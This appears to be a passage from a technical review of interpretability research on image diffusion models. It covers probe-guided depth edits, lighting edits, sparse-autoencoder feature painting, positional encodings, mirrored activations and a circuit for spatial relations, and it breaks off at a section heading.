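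In the language model Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that an unregularised probe predicted people's birth years best, but swapping activations along its direction had no effect on the model's answers. Swapping along a regularised probe's direction roughly halved the error, although that probe predicted birth years less accurately. Chen's probes cannot have failed this badly, because edits made with them changed the pictures. But a better direction might change the pictures more, and a weak result from a probe-guided edit doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule being tested.

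### The added object and the missing test of perspective

Shifting a whole depth map leaves the geometry of the scene intact. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a rule when they added a copy of an object to the depth map and moved it away in stages. But they shrank the distant copy in the target map, so the target obeyed perspective. The experiment therefore tests only whether the model follows a consistent depth map, not what it does with an inconsistent one.

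A test of perspective would have to leave the size of the object open, or set it wrongly. The design that follows is a proposal, not a published experiment. It relies on the formula for a simple camera:

apparent height = focal length × true height / distance

With a focal length of 500 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall is 500 × 1.5 / 5 = 150 pixels tall in the picture at 5 metres, and 75 pixels tall at 10 metres. If an experimenter changes the car's depth from 5 to 10 metres and it stays 150 pixels tall, the model may have broken perspective, or it may have drawn a vehicle 3 metres tall, since 500 × 3 / 10 = 150. The test therefore needs an object of known size, such as a football or a familiar model of car, and preferably a second one nearby for comparison.

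The ground provides another check. If the camera is 1.5 metres above level ground, an object's base appears 500 × 1.5 / distance pixels below the horizon, which is 150 pixels at 5 metres and 75 at 10. The roof of a 1.5-metre-tall car is level with the horizon at any distance. A car 10 metres away that is still 150 pixels tall would rise 75 pixels above the horizon, so it would look twice as tall as a normal car beside it.

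The same geometry suggests that Chen's foreground edits may already contain some evidence. The edits moved each object up or down by at least 90 pixels without changing the size of its mask. In the example above, moving the near car's base up by 90 pixels would leave it 60 pixels below the horizon. That puts the car at 12.5 metres, where it should be only 60 pixels tall. If the model applies perspective, objects that move up should come out smaller than their target masks, and objects that move down should come out larger. The edited pictures could show whether this happened, but the published median Dice coefficient can't, because it mixes errors of size with errors of position.

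An even better test would set the depth only in a small patch at the centre of the object and on the ground beneath it, and let the model determine the outline. At 5, 7.5, 10 and 20 metres, the car should be 150, 100, 75 and 37.5 pixels tall. A model with the fine rule would keep height times distance constant, while a model with only the coarse rule would just draw the car smaller at each greater distance. A switch from a car to a lorry would also be informative, because it would reconcile the size with the distance. The experimenter would need to calibrate the distances first, since MiDaS gives only relative values and makes errors.

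### Moving objects and cameras in depth

Later tools for editing pictures give more control over depth, though their makers wanted convincing pictures and mostly avoided targets that break a rule.

*Readout Guidance* (2023) is the closest to Chen's method. It trains small networks, called readout heads, to read depth, human pose or edges from the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. At each step, it compares the reading with a target and uses the gradient to adjust the model's noise estimate:

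ε̂ = ε + w · ∇ₓ d(r, f(x))

Here ε is the original estimate, x is the current noisy latent, f(x) is the reading, r is the target, d is the distance between them, and w sets the strength. The gradient passes back through the network to the latent, so the method changes the input to each step, and the activations change as a result. The depth results are examples without a score. If the guidance is too strong, the pictures can meet the target but look cartoonish or unrealistic. In any test with an impossible depth map, a strange picture might therefore come from the strength of the edit rather than the broken rule.

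*Diffusion Handles* (Pandey, Hold-Geoffroy and colleagues, 2023) moves a diffusion model's activations through a three-dimensional scene. The method records the activations that produce a picture and uses a depth map to assign each position a point in space. The user moves or rotates the object's points, and the method projects them back onto the picture together with their activations. It then generates a new picture, nudging the latent at each step so that the network's activations approach the moved ones. On ten synthetic scenes, the object's outline overlapped the correct one with an IoU of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Zero123, a model trained to show objects from new angles.

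An object pushed into the distance shrinks because the projection step calculates its new size. The method also uses a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a depth map as input, and the new map already contains the smaller object. The score of 0.87 therefore measures how well the model follows correct geometry it is given, much as in Chen's experiment with the added object.

The shadows are more interesting because the model adds them in response to the object's new position, without anyone specifying them. Pandey and colleagues stop guiding the model after 38 of the 50 steps, and they found that it adds details such as contact shadows and suitable lighting in the remaining steps. But a model that joins familiar fragments could also fit a shadow to the base of an object as a local repair. The evidence is again a set of examples, and the user study asked 22 people which pictures looked more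 plausible overall but did not score the shadows.

*GeoDiffuser* (2024), which presents a competing method, reports that this method's merged depth map can leave part of the object in its original position or lead the model to draw another object of the same type there.

*Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) finds an artificial word that controls the viewpoint from which Stable Diffusion draws a scene. The word acts through cross-attention, so the edit changes the prompt's vectors, and the model has to redraw the whole scene from the new viewpoint.

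### Light and shadow

Chen and colleagues suggested lighting as a property to look for next. It is a good test of spatial understanding because moving a lamp should change shadows and reflections throughout the scene.

Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025), in *PractiLight*, looked for the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that carry information about lighting. They took 100 pairs of pictures that differed only in lighting and recovered the starting noise that would reproduce each picture. While the model regenerated the first picture, they replaced the activations in one type of layer with those from the second. The closer the result came to the second picture, the more information about lighting those layers carried. Replacing self-attention activations gave the closest match on all three measures of similarity, especially in the second half of the U-Net.

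The swap locates the information, but it doesn't show that the model computes shadows from light, because the copied activations already come from a picture with the right shadows. The attention weights are a better hint. In two example scenes, positions that showed a reflection or lit surface drew strongly on the light source early in generation, then shifted towards similar-looking areas, until about the halfway point. A rule would need this kind of long-distance link. An experimenter could test the link by blocking it between a lamp and its reflection and checking whether the reflection disappears.

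Erel and colleagues then built a relighting tool. Using 4,000 computer-made images of simple shapes, they trained a small add-on to estimate where light falls directly in a picture. They used the add-on's gradient to steer the model towards a new light map. Across 180 pictures, steering reduced the difference between the estimated and target maps from 0.23 to 0.13. People preferred the new tool's relighting to that of IC-Light, a tool trained on about 10 million images, in 67% of comparisons. Adding shadows was easier than removing them completely.

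However, the new shadows are weak evidence that the model has learned a rule. The target map comes from a 3D renderer, which calculates where direct light falls, and a separate control network gives the model the edges of hard shadows. The edit therefore supplies the shadow's position, just as it supplied the smaller size in Chen's experiment. The systems *LightMover* (2026) and *TokenLight* (2026) are even weaker evidence of what a model learns from ordinary pictures, because their developers trained them to change lighting.

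Morita, Frolov and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Light-Guided Text-to-Image Diffusion Model via Initial Noise Manipulation* that one of the four channels in SDXL's starting noise strongly affects brightness and the apparent direction of the light. Their method multiplies that channel by 1 + m, where m is 1 at the chosen light source and falls to 0 with distance, and then runs the model as usual, without specifying where the shadow should go. Because the method changes the starting noise and not the activations, it is not strictly an internal edit.

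With prompts for pictures of cats and dogs, the method put the shadow on the side away from the light in 77% to 79% of the pictures, according to a shadow detector. Asking for the light direction in the prompt instead worked in about 52%, close to chance.

This is the best measurement so far of a shadow responding to a change in light, but it tests only a coarse rule, because the score depends on which side the shadow falls on and not on its length or shape. The result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the edit brightens one side of the picture and the detector counts the darker side of the animal or the ground as the shadow. Running the detector on finished pictures with the same brightness gradient added would show how much of the 77% comes from this.

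Morita and colleagues also noticed that the animals tended to turn towards the light, even when a control network fixed their outlines to face another way. Optics does not require this, and it likely comes from the training data, in which photographers often pose their subjects facing the light. The same edit therefore seems to reproduce this habit as well as change the direction of the shadows.

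## Painting learned features where they do not belong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of features at once without labels, whereas a probe finds only the property that a researcher trained it to find. Many SAE features stand for recognisable objects, textures or actions. An experimenter can add one of these features at chosen places in a picture while the model is making it, including places where the feature does not belong, such as a mouth where there is no face. Most of these experiments use SDXL-Turbo, which makes a picture in one to four steps.

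### How a sparse autoencoder works

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on SDXL-Turbo's transformer blocks, the parts of the U-Net that contain the attention layers. At each grid position, a block adds an update h, a vector of 1,280 numbers, to the vector it receives. The SAE's encoder turns this update into 5,120 coefficients:

s = ReLU(TopK(W(h − b) + c))

W, b and c are learned. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones that remain. The decoder then rebuilds the update as a weighted sum:

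ĥ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s₅₁₂₀f₅₁₂₀

Each f is a feature, a direction of length 1 in activation space. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. With k = 10, the SAE can use at most ten features to describe each position, and this limit tends to make the features represent recognisable things. The training data for each block was 384 million updates from 1.5 million captions.

The reconstruction is imperfect. With k = 10, it captured between 59% and 74% of the variance, depending on the block. Surkov and colleagues therefore leave the original update in place and add the feature directly:

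h_new = h + A · f

A is the strength at that position. It is zero outside the painted area, and a negative value removes the feature. Painting a 3 × 3 area on the 16 × 16 grid changes nine of the 256 vectors, which corresponds to a patch 96 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture. Adding one feature also adds a little of others, because 5,120 directions can't all be at right angles in a space of 1,280 dimensions.

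### What each block controls

SDXL-Turbo has 11 of these transformer blocks. Surkov and colleagues switched each one off in turn and trained SAEs on the four that mattered most. They also ran the model with an empty prompt and only one feature active at a block, to see what that feature produces on its own.

| Block | Effect of switching it off | What a single feature draws with an empty prompt |
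|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Changes the composition, including object sizes, orientation and framing | Recognisable things |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | Not shown |
| up.0.0 | Removes local details | Abstract shapes |
| up.0.1 | Removes most colour and texture | Textures |

To measure how recognisable the down.2.1 pictures were, the researchers had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature based on the pictures that activated it most. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, gave the single-feature pictures 0.19 against these captions, compared with 0.21 for pictures that strongly activated the feature and 0.12 for random pictures. So one direction at one block is often enough to produce what it represents. The project's website, EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, uses the single-feature pictures as previews of the features.

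The choice of block limits which rules an edit can test. In pictures where a feature was already active, Surkov and colleagues strengthened it and measured the change in pixel colour on a scale up to 765. For down.2.1, the average change was 129 inside the active area and 106 outside it, compared with 99 and 35 for up.0.1. A misplaced object at down.2.1 may therefore disturb the whole picture, so a change far from the edit is not necessarily a response to a rule. Edits at up.0.1 stay local, but they mostly change surfaces. An edit there can paint tiger stripes on a pirate's face, but it comes too late to test where a tiger can stand.

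### Moving features between pictures

Surkov and colleagues built an editing test called RIEBench to measure these effects. The model makes two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. A segmentation model outlines the two animals. The researchers score each feature by subtracting its share of the total activation inside the bunny from its share inside the pig, so a feature that makes up 8% of the total in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.07. They then generate the bunny picture again while adding the highest-scoring features and, for most types of edit, subtracting the lowest-scoring ones.

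The test has 296 examples in nine categories, ranging from 20 pose changes to 47 style changes. Each result gets two scores, one for how much the picture differs from the original and one for how well it matches the new prompt. For the same amount of change, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than edits made with individual neurons or whole activation vectors in eight of the nine categories.

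The exception was deleting objects. In one example, the researchers removed a laptop from in front of a lion in a suit, and a laptop appeared somewhere else. They describe this as a common failure. The prompt for the edited picture still included a laptop, which is a simpler explanation than a learned rule that the scene must contain one, as with the conference-room chairs that survived removal in the GAN experiments.

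RIEBench is a weak test of misplaced features, because each feature comes from a picture with nearly the same layout and goes into a similar place. Surkov and colleagues think this similarity is why features from up.0.0, which need a relevant context, did so well on the benchmark.

### Other models, and a false kind of suppression

The features also work in models that the SAEs never saw in training. Surkov and colleagues used them in four-step SDXL-Turbo and in the original SDXL with 25 steps. SDXL has a complication that could mislead anyone who tests visual rules. It uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

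ε̂ = ε₀ + ω(ε₁ − ε₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise estimate with the prompt, ε₀ is the estimate without it, and ω is often about 7.5. Suppose adding a feature shifts an estimate by δ. If the experimenter adds it in both runs, the difference between the estimates stays the same and the result shifts by only δ. If the experimenter adds it only in the run with the prompt, the result shifts by 7.5δ. Adding it in that run and subtracting it in the other shifts the result by (2 × 7.5 − 1)δ = 14δ.

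The real network is not this linear, but the pattern matches what Surkov and colleagues saw. When they added a tiger-texture feature in both runs, no stripes were visible, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it in only one run. An experimenter who didn't know about guidance might have concluded that the model was suppressing tiger stripes on a pirate.

For FLUX-schnell, a diffusion transformer, they trained a new SAE with 12,288 features on layer 18. Its features also worked in FLUX-dev with 25 steps. To get good pictures, they added the feature to the output of layer 18 and every layer after it. This is sensible for an editing tool but unhelpful for testing visual rules, because the later layers can do little to cancel a misplaced object. They present the FLUX results as examples, without scores.

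### Painting on a grid

Goodfire turned the idea into a public painting tool, Paint With Ember, in 2025. It works at block down.2.1 of SDXL-Turbo and uses an SAE with 10,240 features. On average, ten features are active per patch, but complicated patches can have more and plain ones fewer.

A whole picture can have hundreds of active features, too many to paint with by hand. Goodfire groups them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates one large table as the product of two smaller ones:

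V ≈ P · Q

V has a row for each of the 256 patches and a column for each of the 10,240 features. P gives the strength of each factor in each patch, and Q lists the features that make up each factor. No entry can be negative, so factors can only add to one another. Three to eight factors usually divided a picture most naturally.

In one of Goodfire's examples, three factors correspond to background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field, so the canvas is a 16 × 16 × 3 grid of 768 strengths. The edit below is an illustration with invented numbers.

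1. The patch in row 10, column 5 has strengths of 0 for trees, 5 for horse and 1 for grass. The patch in row 3, column 5 has strengths of 6, 0 and 0.
2. The horse factor consists of 0.8 of a "horse body" feature and 0.2 of a "running legs" feature. The patch in row 10 therefore contains 5 × 0.8 = 4 units of horse body and 5 × 0.2 = 1 unit of running legs, plus some grass.
3. The user drags the horse up by seven rows, or 224 pixels, and erases the trees behind it. The patch in row 3 now has strengths of 0, 5 and 0, and the patch in row 10 keeps only its grass.
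4. The tool multiplies the new strengths by Q to get the features for each patch, and the SAE's decoder turns them into activations.
5. The tool injects these activations at down.2.1, and the rest of the network draws the picture.

The activations now represent a horse among the treetops with no ground under it. The later layers could draw a floating horse, put a hill beneath it, or turn it into something that belongs in a tree. Goodfire does not report a test like this, but researchers could use the tool to run one.

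Factors also matter for interpreting failures. No single feature in Goodfire's SAE represents a complete cat's head. The factor for a cat's head combines several features, and painting with only the strongest of them produced an odd creature. If an experimenter paints one feature in a strange place and gets a strange result, the cause may be an incomplete feature. The experimenter can attribute the result to the location only if the same feature works in an ordinary place.

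### What the odd placements did

The researchers' own descriptions of unusual edits fit the four outcomes reasonably well, though not always neatly.

| Edit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Hands on face in distress" added to animals and a Minecraft figure (Goodfire) | Each raises its own kind of limb to its own face | Adaptation |
| "Fighting" painted between two animals (Goodfire) | They face each other and bare their teeth | Adaptation |
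| An open mouth painted alone (Goodfire) | A mouth without a body | Literal rendering |
| Painted features that conflict with the prompt (Goodfire) | Unpredictable | Unclear |

The distress feature results are evidence against simple copying, but monkeys covering their faces are a popular subject for pictures, so the model may have seen many of them. The Minecraft figure is more convincing, since pictures of block arms raised to a block face are probably much rarer. A snake would be a harder test because it has no limb to raise. The model would have to leave the gesture out, invent an arm or find some other way to show distress.

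The fighting feature comes closest to a spatial rule. When the user paints it between two animals, they turn to face each other, so the same feature turns each animal in a different direction depending on where it stands. This goes beyond pasting a fragment into the painted area. However, the rule is coarse, and the feature may only reproduce a familiar arrangement, since pictures of fighting animals nearly always show them face to face. Painting the feature above or behind the animals would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that uses the painted region's position should turn them differently.

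The open mouth is only a weak violation, because close-ups and logos often show mouths alone. A mouth on a brick wall would be a better test.

Goodfire says little about conflicts between the prompt and the painted features, except that the two can interact in unintuitive ways. After trying the tool with users, it restricted the prompt to describing style. An experimenter therefore needs to control the prompt as carefully as the feature. If the prompt describes an empty sky and the experimenter paints a horse there, the horse may disappear because of the text rather than any rule about where horses go.

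These demonstrations show that the results are possible, but Goodfire gives no success rates, so we can't tell how often they happen. A feature that adapts well in one picture out of 20 could produce the same demonstrations as one that adapts every time.

### When the layout is still open

SDXL-Turbo makes a picture in so few steps that experiments on it show little about timing. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) ran Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of generation.

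They first tested how early in generation the layout can be predicted. They labelled each feature with the objects whose outlines it tended to match, then used the active features to predict where each noun in the prompt would appear. At the first step, the predicted areas overlapped the final objects with an intersection over union of about 0.26. This is a rough match, and placing every object in the centre would also score above zero, but the model's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. The predictions had nearly stopped improving by the middle of generation.

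They then tried to force objects into one quarter of the picture. If S is the chosen quarter and F is the sum of the features for the object, the edit is

h_new = h + βF inside S, and h_new = h − F everywhere else

where β sets the strength. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a car, a bird and a door, in all four quarters. An edit succeeded if the centre of the object, as located by a segmentation model, fell in the right quarter. For style, they added a single feature across the whole picture, such as one for a cartoon look, and counted a success if the CLIP similarity to that style went up at all.

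| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (chance is 25%) | Style edit succeeds | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. (The paper's text swaps the early and final style scores, so the table here follows the paper's results table.) The style scores are easy to raise because even a tiny increase counts. Final-stage edits scored 78% although their only visible effect was a slight change in texture. The placement scores are more meaningful, and they fall to chance level.

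When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a book to the upper left of a scene during the middle stage of generation, the large book stayed where it was, and a tea cup in the upper left turned into a book. The objects' locations were already settled, but the identity of one could still change. This is a kind of adaptation, since the new book took the place of an existing object. Other middle-stage edits only distorted the picture.

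Part of the decline could come from editing in the wrong place. Tinaz and colleagues always edited the middle block of the U-Net. *SharedSAE* (2026), which used one SAE for all blocks and steps, found that concept-related activity moves from early blocks towards later ones as denoising proceeds, so the middle block may control less of an object in later steps. But Chen and colleagues edited other layers in a similar model and also found that late edits could not move objects effectively, so the layout probably does become fixed.

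Work on how activations change over time supports this. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded activations at every tenth step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and predicted each one from the one before:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation at one recorded step and rᵢ is the part that the linear prediction misses. The predictions alone explained about 67% of the variance in the later steps, so much of the activation carries over from earlier steps. The SAE is trained on the first activation and the residuals rᵢ, which ties each feature to the time when new information appears. When the prompt was switched partway through generation, the few features that changed most revealed when the switch had happened. The same method might show whether a misplaced object is missing from the final image because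 the model corrected it at a later step or because the edit never took effect.

### The difficulty of breaking a spatial rule

These results create a problem for an experimenter who wants to put an object where it doesn't belong. Edits in the early steps can move objects, but the surroundings can still change too. If someone paints a door in the upper left before the sky has formed, the model may put a building there. The door would then obey the rule, and the experiment would have tested whether the model can build a scene around a door. The high LPIPS score for early style edits shows how much of the picture can change at this stage.

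By the middle steps the sky is in place, but it may be too late to add a door, so a missing door would prove little. The tea cup suggests a compromise, replacing one object with another of similar size. An experimenter could let a bird take shape in the sky and then try to turn it into a door.

The strength of the edit is another problem. Tinaz and colleagues set this strength, β, to 4,000 in the early steps, ten times its value in the middle steps. They suspect that skip connections and the guidance run without a prompt carry information around the edit. An edit strong enough to overcome these paths might also overcome whatever normally enforces a rule. A useful experiment would therefore vary both the strength and the number of edited steps, and compare each misplaced object with the same object in a normal place.

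### Measuring implausibility

No published study seems to measure how the success of a feature edit depends on how implausible the placement is. The closest is *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which added single SAE features to diffusion transformers, including the one-step models SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Its benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 changes tested in ten contexts each. In half of the cases, the prompt leaves the property being changed unspecified, and in the other half it specifies something incompatible with the change. For example, one edit should make a rose bloom whether the prompt asks for "a single rose" or "a single closed rose bud".

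A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement that came from a direction calculated with the target picture's own activations. This is a best case, because Xu and colleagues chose the most successful of ten strengths for each picture using the same scorer that measured success. Colours and textures were comparatively easy to change, while shapes and states, such as opening a closed umbrella, were harder. That is discouraging for spatial tests, since a misplaced object needs the right shape as well as the right colour and texture. The edits in this benchmark also contradict the prompt rather than the rest of the scene, as when a rose in a garden is changed to full bloom.

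A direct test could borrow from Schouten and colleagues, who mapped where objects can go by having a model fill in marked boxes. In one of their studies, people looked at nine possible boxes for an object in a scene and picked the three most plausible based on position, size and shape. With enough of these choices, an experimenter could give each box a plausibility score, then add the same feature at the same strength in each one and record how often each of the four outcomes occurs.

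Some places in an image are harder to edit than others, so the test would need at least two objects that belong in different places. Suppose a bird feature succeeds in 80% of attempts in the sky and 40% on a road, while a car feature succeeds in 20% in the sky and 80% on the road. Neither place is harder to edit for both objects, so the difference comes from how well each object fits its surroundings. Tinaz and colleagues tested both cars and birds, but their published score averages over all objects and quarters of the image. The quarters are also a poor guide to plausibility, because a car in the upper half of a picture may be farther up the road.

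## Changing position itself: flipped activations and edited spatial relations

A painted feature has no location until the experimenter chooses where to add it. Other experiments keep the content the same and change its location. Some mirror the whole grid of activations partway through the network, some alter the signal that makes a model put a square above a circle, and some move an object across the picture during generation.

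### How a network represents position

The attention formula contains no positions. If someone shuffled the patches of a picture, an attention layer would compute the same outputs in the shuffled order. Transformers therefore need explicit position codes, which *Geometry without Position?* (2026) divides into absolute, relative and rotary codes. An absolute code is a vector for each place in the grid, which the network adds to the patch there. A relative code adjusts the match between two patches according to how far apart they are. A rotary code, which FLUX uses, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, each with only two numbers, the match is

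q · k = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between them before the rotation and θ is the rotation per position. Only the difference m − n matters, so two patches three cells apart match in the same way anywhere in the picture.

Content is a poor substitute for position codes. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that vision transformers without these codes still develop some spatial structure, but it follows the content, and shuffling the patches makes it collapse.

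Bai, Li and Huang (2025), in *Positional Encoding Field*, perturbed the position codes in diffusion transformers and still got globally coherent pictures. They conclude that patches are surprisingly independent of one another and that coherence comes mainly from the codes. They then added depth to the codes, which lets a user edit a scene's layout in three dimensions. An ordinary diffusion transformer has no depth code to change, so this method can't test what such a model has learned about distance.

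Position codes can also fail in a way that looks like a missing visual rule. *ScrollScape* (2026) reports that rotary positions beyond the range used in training often lead to repeated objects and fragmented space. If a model draws two suns in a very wide panorama but only one in every picture of normal width, the cause is the unfamiliar codes rather than a failure to learn that the sky has one sun.

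Stable Diffusion's U-Net learns to encode position in the image, even though it has no explicit position code. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) added a little noise to 500 photographs and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They trained linear probes to predict an activation vector's row and column from that vector alone. On new photographs, the probes were right more than 90% of the time in the network's lower blocks, where the grid is small. Probes on the upper blocks did worse, even when predicting only a larger region. Loos and Linhardt found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-Turbo.

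The learned position code may start at the edges. Activations in the four corners were more alike when those parts of the photograph lay at the true edge of the picture than when the same parts lay slightly further in. Loos and Linhardt suggest this may be part of how the network computes position. A convolution at the edge has no neighbours on one side, which would give it a cue to start from. They measured the code but did not edit it, and they leave its role in generation open.

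The learned code matters to anyone who moves activations. If a vector contains both "dog" and "upper left", copying it to the lower right also copies the old location. The conflicting location signals may then spoil the picture, even if the dog suits its new surroundings. The unusually large activations that Loos and Linhardt found in about a quarter of the photographs in Stable Diffusion 1.5 pose a similar risk. They mostly fill 2 × 2 blocks of the grid and don't seem to describe only the local content. They may store information about the whole picture, so overwriting one could have effects far from the edit.

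### Mirroring the activations

Mirroring the whole grid of activations changes where everything is but keeps the arrangement of the scene. Faramarzi and colleagues (July 2026) used four reflections: left to right, top to bottom, and across each of the two diagonals. They left out rotations because rotations do not work reliably on Stable Diffusion's latents.

Their main principle is that any parts of the network that combine their results must have the same orientation. For one attention head, let Π stand for the rearrangement of patches that a reflection produces. Then

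Attention(ΠQ, ΠK, ΠV) = Π · Attention(Q, K, V)

so mirroring the queries, keys and values together gives exactly the mirrored output. Each patch still draws on the same partners, which have moved with it.

Suppose a shadow patch at the far right of the grid takes information from a lamp patch at the far left. If the experimenter mirrors the queries, keys and values together, the two patches swap sides and the shadow still takes information from the lamp. If only the values are mirrored, the patch at the far right still takes information from the far left, but the value there is now the shadow's own. The shadow no longer gets information from the lamp, although the model's knowledge of shadows may be intact.

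A transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel and mixes their outputs at each position, so those outputs also have to line up spatially. If only one head's output is mirrored on a grid 16 cells wide, the cell in column 2 combines the other heads' outputs for column 2 with the mirrored head's output for column 15.

In a U-Net, the same problem arises where a skip connection joins the main path. If the network adds the two grids a and b, mirroring only a gives Πa + b, while the correct mirrored result is Πa + Πb. These are equal only if b is its own mirror image. Mirroring both grids solves the problem for addition, but a real U-Net usually applies convolutions after the join. The paper's proof assumes that mirroring the input to this step mirrors its output, which is generally not true of a 3 × 3 convolution. For example, a filter that responds to a dark area on the left of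 a bright one responds differently when the two swap sides. Mirroring both grids may therefore still distort the picture somewhat.

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.1. Faramarzi and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on 500 photographs of cats and dogs, applying one random reflection at one random place in the network at a time. They compared seven versions:

- one without flips
- two with consistent flips, in the attention layers or across connected paths more generally
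- the same two with flips in only half of the training batches
- two with inconsistent flips, in part of the attention computation or on one side of a skip connection

One of their measures compares the clean activations A with the activations Ã from a run with a flip, after mirroring the latter back with T⁻¹:

shift = mean of |A − T⁻¹(Ã)|

A perfectly mirrored computation would score 0. Another measure, drift, is the squared distance between the centres of the two activation maps. The versions with consistent flips in half of the batches best balanced stable activations with accurate noise estimates. They did better on the spatial measures than both the inconsistent versions and the versions with consistent flips in every batch. Their picture quality stayed competitive across 500 generated pictures for each version, seed and checkpoint.

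The flips changed the model's weights during training, and the final evaluation ran without flips. The pictures therefore show the after-effects of training with mismatched activations, rather than what an unmodified Stable Diffusion model produces when its activations are mirrored.

Two smaller tests come closer to that. In a pretrained vision transformer, Faramarzi and colleagues mirrored all the patch vectors at the fifth block and let the network continue. In the head they examined, attention stayed on the same parts of the object, at their mirrored locations. They also tested artificial attention patterns as a stand-in for a diffusion transformer. Flipping queries, keys and values together produced the correct mirrored pattern, but flipping only the output produced a shifted and distorted one. Neither test generated a picture. Faramarzi and colleagues also argue that small mismatches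 could build up over many denoising steps, which is plausible but rests on an approximate calculation.

### Telling a broken computation from a broken rule

A street mirrored from left to right is still a possible street, with almost no visual rules broken except those for lettering and the side of the road people drive on. If flipping the activations left to right ruins a picture, the likely cause is a mismatch inside the network, and the failure is not evidence about whether the model understands streets.

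Unlike a left-right flip, a top-bottom flip puts the ground above the sky. Both flips are equally easy to make consistent in an attention layer, so the left-right flip could serve as a control. If it gave good mirrored pictures while the top-bottom flip led the model to redraw the ground at the bottom, that would suggest the model has learned a rule about which way up a scene goes. Convolutions make the control imperfect, since training pictures show most things facing both left and right but few things upside down. Faramarzi and colleagues chose among the four reflections at random and did not report separate results, so their study doesn't make this comparison.

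### A circuit for "above" and "left of"

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced a spatial relation from the prompt to the picture, attention head by attention head. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 computer-made pictures, each 128 pixels square. Each picture shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. A caption gives their relation, such as "red triangle is above blue circle". The captions word each relation in several ways and leave out each colour word half of the time. The tests cover eight relations, which are left, right, above, below and the four diagonals.

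The largest model has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each, and divides the picture into 8 × 8 patches with absolute position codes. The prompt can influence the picture only through cross-attention. Wang and colleagues compared different ways of turning the prompt into vectors:

- T5, a pretrained language model, gives each word a code that depends on the whole sentence.
- The random encoder gives each word a fixed random vector and adds a code for its place in the sentence. It knows nothing about language, and the vector for "circle" is the same whatever words surround it.
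- A second random encoder leaves out the places, so the model receives an unordered bag of words.

The main score tests only a coarse rule. "Above" counts as correct if the first shape's centre is more than 8 pixels higher than the second's, however far it is to the side, and a diagonal relation requires a difference of more than 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically. A strict score requires the exact relation out of eight, so "above" allows a sideways difference of only 5 pixels.

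With the bag of words, the model drew the right colours on the right shapes in 42% of pictures, and in half of those (21% of all pictures) it also got the relation right. Half is the expected share, because such a model can learn from "above" that one object goes over the other, but has no information about which one goes on top. With the other two encoders, the model scored above 80%. In both cases it learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour goes with which shape, and finally the relations.

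Wang and colleagues recorded more than 10 million attention maps to find the responsible parts of the model with random word codes. They grouped the patches by object and the words by type, then averaged the attention between groups over the denoising steps. Head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) dominated the attention between the first object in the prompt and the relation words.

This relation head is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is pure noise and there are no objects to respond to. It works by matching the relation word with the position codes:

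Φ = (P · W_Q)(r · W_K)ᵀ

P holds the position codes of the 64 patches, r is the vector for the relation word, and W_Q and W_K are the head's learned weights. Together they give one number for each patch. For "above", the numbers rise smoothly towards the top of the picture. For "below and to the right", the map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". If "below" runs from −1 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and "right" runs from −1 at the left to 1 at the right, the sum peaks at 2 in the lower right corner.

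The relation head tags the patches where the first object should go. A second head, L4H3, then connects the tagged patches to the word for the right shape. This object head is most active from about the fourth to the eighth of the 14 steps. When Wang and colleagues gave the object head only the position codes and the relation head's output, the tagged patches attended to the word "square". Without the relation head's output, there was no clear pattern.

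They also removed the heads' contributions one at a time. Cutting the link between L2H8 and the relation words reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while other heads had negligible effects. The remaining 33% is close to the 30% expected by chance. In the training pictures, the shapes' centres can lie anywhere in a range of about 94 pixels in each direction. If two shapes are placed there at random, one is more than 8 pixels above the other about 42% of the time, and they meet the loose rule for a diagonal about 0.42² ≈ 18% of the time, which gives an average of 30% over the eight relations. Without this head, the model therefore seems to place the objects almost at random. Removing the object head's link to the shape words reduced shape accuracy less, from 90% to 76%, so other heads probably supply some of the same information.

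This is good evidence that the model computes an internal variable for location and uses it to place objects. The relation head works the same way whatever the shapes are, which neither copying nor joining familiar fragments would explain. However, every training caption includes the relation, so the model learned to follow an instruction about position. That is easier than discovering a rule from pictures alone, such as that shadows fall away from the sun.

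### Moving an object by changing one word's code

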